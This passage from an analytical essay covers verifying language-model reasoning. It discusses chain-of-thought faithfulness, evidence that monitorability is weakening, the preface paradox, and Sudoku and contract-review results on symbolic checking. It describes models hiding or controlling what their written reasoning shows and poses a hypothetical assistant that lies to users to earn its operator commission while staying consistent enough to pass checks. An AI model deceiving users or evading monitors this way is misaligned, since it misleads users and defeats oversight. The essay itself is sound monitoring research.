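The errors planted in the mathematics problems were of a different kind, but the pattern held when Jia and Mu used the same kinds of error on different tasks. So a bad step is a stronger sign that the answer is wrong when the problem is hard for the model. This may partly explain why so many answers were right even though their reasoning failed VeriCoT's check.

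Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the written reasoning carries no signal for a monitor. That seems too strong, because a model can also reach the right answer by recognising the planted error and working around it. Of the continuations that still reached the right answer, the judging model classed between 4.0% and 89.2% as silently ignoring the error, depending on its instructions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) concludes more cautiously from similar cases that the model may have used steps it didn't write down.

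Written reasoning may become a weaker guide as models improve. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. Better models need it less often. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with better initial training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Later training can also give them more control over what their reasoning shows. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

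### A consistent record can be false

Suppose the assistant's operator earns commission on Monday tours, and the assistant lies to sell them. It asserts M, and when the notice arrives it replies with R, the false claim that the notice is a year old. Nothing in the record attacks R, so the grounded extension includes both R and M, and an outsider who recomputes it will get the same result. The conversation verifier has no defence against such lies either, because its rule for recording observations assumes that speakers are sincere.

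Facts from outside the conversation, such as a date printed on the notice, can expose the lie. Each fact the checker can find out independently makes the lie harder to maintain, because the liar has to stay consistent with it. Checking the assistant's claims only against each other does very little to make lying harder.

Conversely, a sensible person's beliefs can be inconsistent. David Makinson, later one of the founders of AGM, described the preface paradox in 1965. An author has checked every sentence of a book and believes each one. The author also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, and so writes in the preface that some sentence in this one is surely wrong. Each belief is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

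The usual probabilistic reply is that belief comes in degrees. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. If errors are independent, the chance that all the claims are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author can therefore be 99% confident in each claim and about 95% confident that at least one is false, without inconsistency.

The probabilistic reply requires giving up the natural principle that anyone who believes P and believes Q should also believe "P and Q". If "believe" means "consider at least 99% likely", the principle fails because the risks add up. Some philosophers would rather keep the principle and deny that the author fully believes every sentence. The probabilistic reply is more useful for a monitor because it puts a limit on the risk. The chance that a validly derived conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the chances that its premises are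 false. If ten premises are each 99% likely, the conclusion is at least 90% likely, but with 100 such premises this limit no longer guarantees anything.

The same arithmetic shows which contradictions deserve attention. If *n* claims can't all be true, at least one of them has a chance of 1/*n* or more of being false. With two claims, that minimum is 1 in 2. With the 300 claims and the preface, it is only 1 in 301, which gives little reason to distrust any particular sentence. A monitor could therefore rank conflicts by the size of the smallest set of claims that produces them, starting with the smallest.

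The systems would treat the preface differently. A solver that used these probabilities as weights, and couldn't break the rules of logic, would face a penalty of 0.95 for denying the preface or 0.99 for denying one of the other claims, so it would deny the preface. The resulting record would be consistent, but it would imply that the book is free of errors, which has only a 5% chance of being true. Doyle's system would drop an arbitrary assumption. De Kleer's would record one enormous nogood, but a conclusion that needs only a few of the claims would keep its label, which is close to how the author should reason.

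### Which gains would survive stronger models

Most of the tests used models well behind those of late 2026, and some of the benefits clearly depend on those models' weaknesses. In one test by He and colleagues, a series of edits changes the facts behind a conclusion, and the model has to judge the conclusion again after each edit. The conversation verifier raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 8.5% to 39.6% and GPT-4o's from 34.5% to 50.8%, so the stronger model gained about half as many percentage points.

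In another test, the models had to combine facts from a long list in which later entries replaced earlier ones. The verifier beat an ordinary search of the list by 60 to 65 percentage points for all five models. The search returned outdated facts alongside current ones, and even GPT-4o couldn't reliably tell them apart, though a newer model might.

Even GPT-4o easily followed links that someone had already written down. In a test by He and colleagues, it received the dependencies in 64 scenarios and had to identify which steps would lose their support after a retraction. It was right in all 64 when it saw only the relevant chain, and in 61 when it had to find the chain in a 51,000-token document. The engine was right in all 64, so accuracy is a weak argument for using it on this task. Its better advantages are that it takes less than a microsecond and always gives the same result for the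 same record.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that reviews contracts against an organisation's policies. The system made the same decision in all ten runs for 97.0% of policy-contract pairs. The results suggest that performance depends mainly on extracting precise facts rather than on open-ended reasoning. In one comparison, stating the policy more explicitly raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, a gain that doesn't obviously require a solver.

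Better models should extract facts and links more accurately, which would help the symbolic systems. They should also do better working alone, so the gap in accuracy between the two approaches will probably shrink. The symbolic systems should still have the advantage of repeatable verdicts. Having people review the rules should also remain useful, because a better model still can't know how a company intends to apply an unclear policy. VeriCoT's weakness could get worse if stronger models become better at finding plausible premises for bad steps.

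### The case for certified answers

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make a strong case for symbolic checking that doesn't depend on models being bad at logic. They argue that it should take priority over relying on a neural network alone when someone can specify hard constraints, checking an answer is easy compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences.

Kong and colleagues' main example is Sudoku. SATNet, a neural network trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, solved 98.3% of similar puzzles but only 3.2% of those with 17 to 34 digits, although the rules were the same. They also distinguish average accuracy from a certificate for a particular answer. If a model is right 99.9% of the time, a user still can't tell whether a given answer is one of the exceptions, whereas a checker can test that answer directly. In their design, every answer must pass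 the checker, and a conventional solver takes over if the network keeps failing.

They answer the claim that larger models will solve the problem by pointing out that GPT-5 scored only 33% on a set of hard Sudoku variants. That is weak evidence now, because GPT-5 dates from 2025. They argue more convincingly that checking a completed grid takes less than a microsecond, so there is little reason to rely on a huge network to get the grid right without a check. They also answer the objection that real constraints are messy by arguing that certifying part of an answer is better than certifying none.

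The argument works best when the rules are already formal. A Sudoku grid needs no interpretation, and its rules are complete. In the museum example, someone has to decide what "closed on Monday" means before anything can be checked. Kong and colleagues list translation errors among the ways that models misuse solvers, but they also argue that a sound checker preserves the guarantee when a language model does the translating. That guarantee applies to the formula, which may not match the sentence the user asked about.

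Some of their examples outside Sudoku also don't amount to certification. In one, GPT-4's success rate on programming problems rose from 80% to 91% when it could revise its code after running tests, but the model wrote those tests itself. Passing them is only evidence that the code works, much as following from VeriCoT's supplied premises is only evidence that a step is sound. In another, a prover that used Lean to check its work throughout scored 95%, while a different prover scored about 53% in a single attempt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checker.

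When a proposed Sudoku grid fails, a solver can find the right one from the clues, but no solver can derive a museum's opening hours from a contradictory conversation. The reply about partial certification still applies, provided the output shows which part the checker covered. A program could certify that a Monday visit follows from the recorded opening hours and travel dates, and list the opening hours separately for the user to confirm with the museum.
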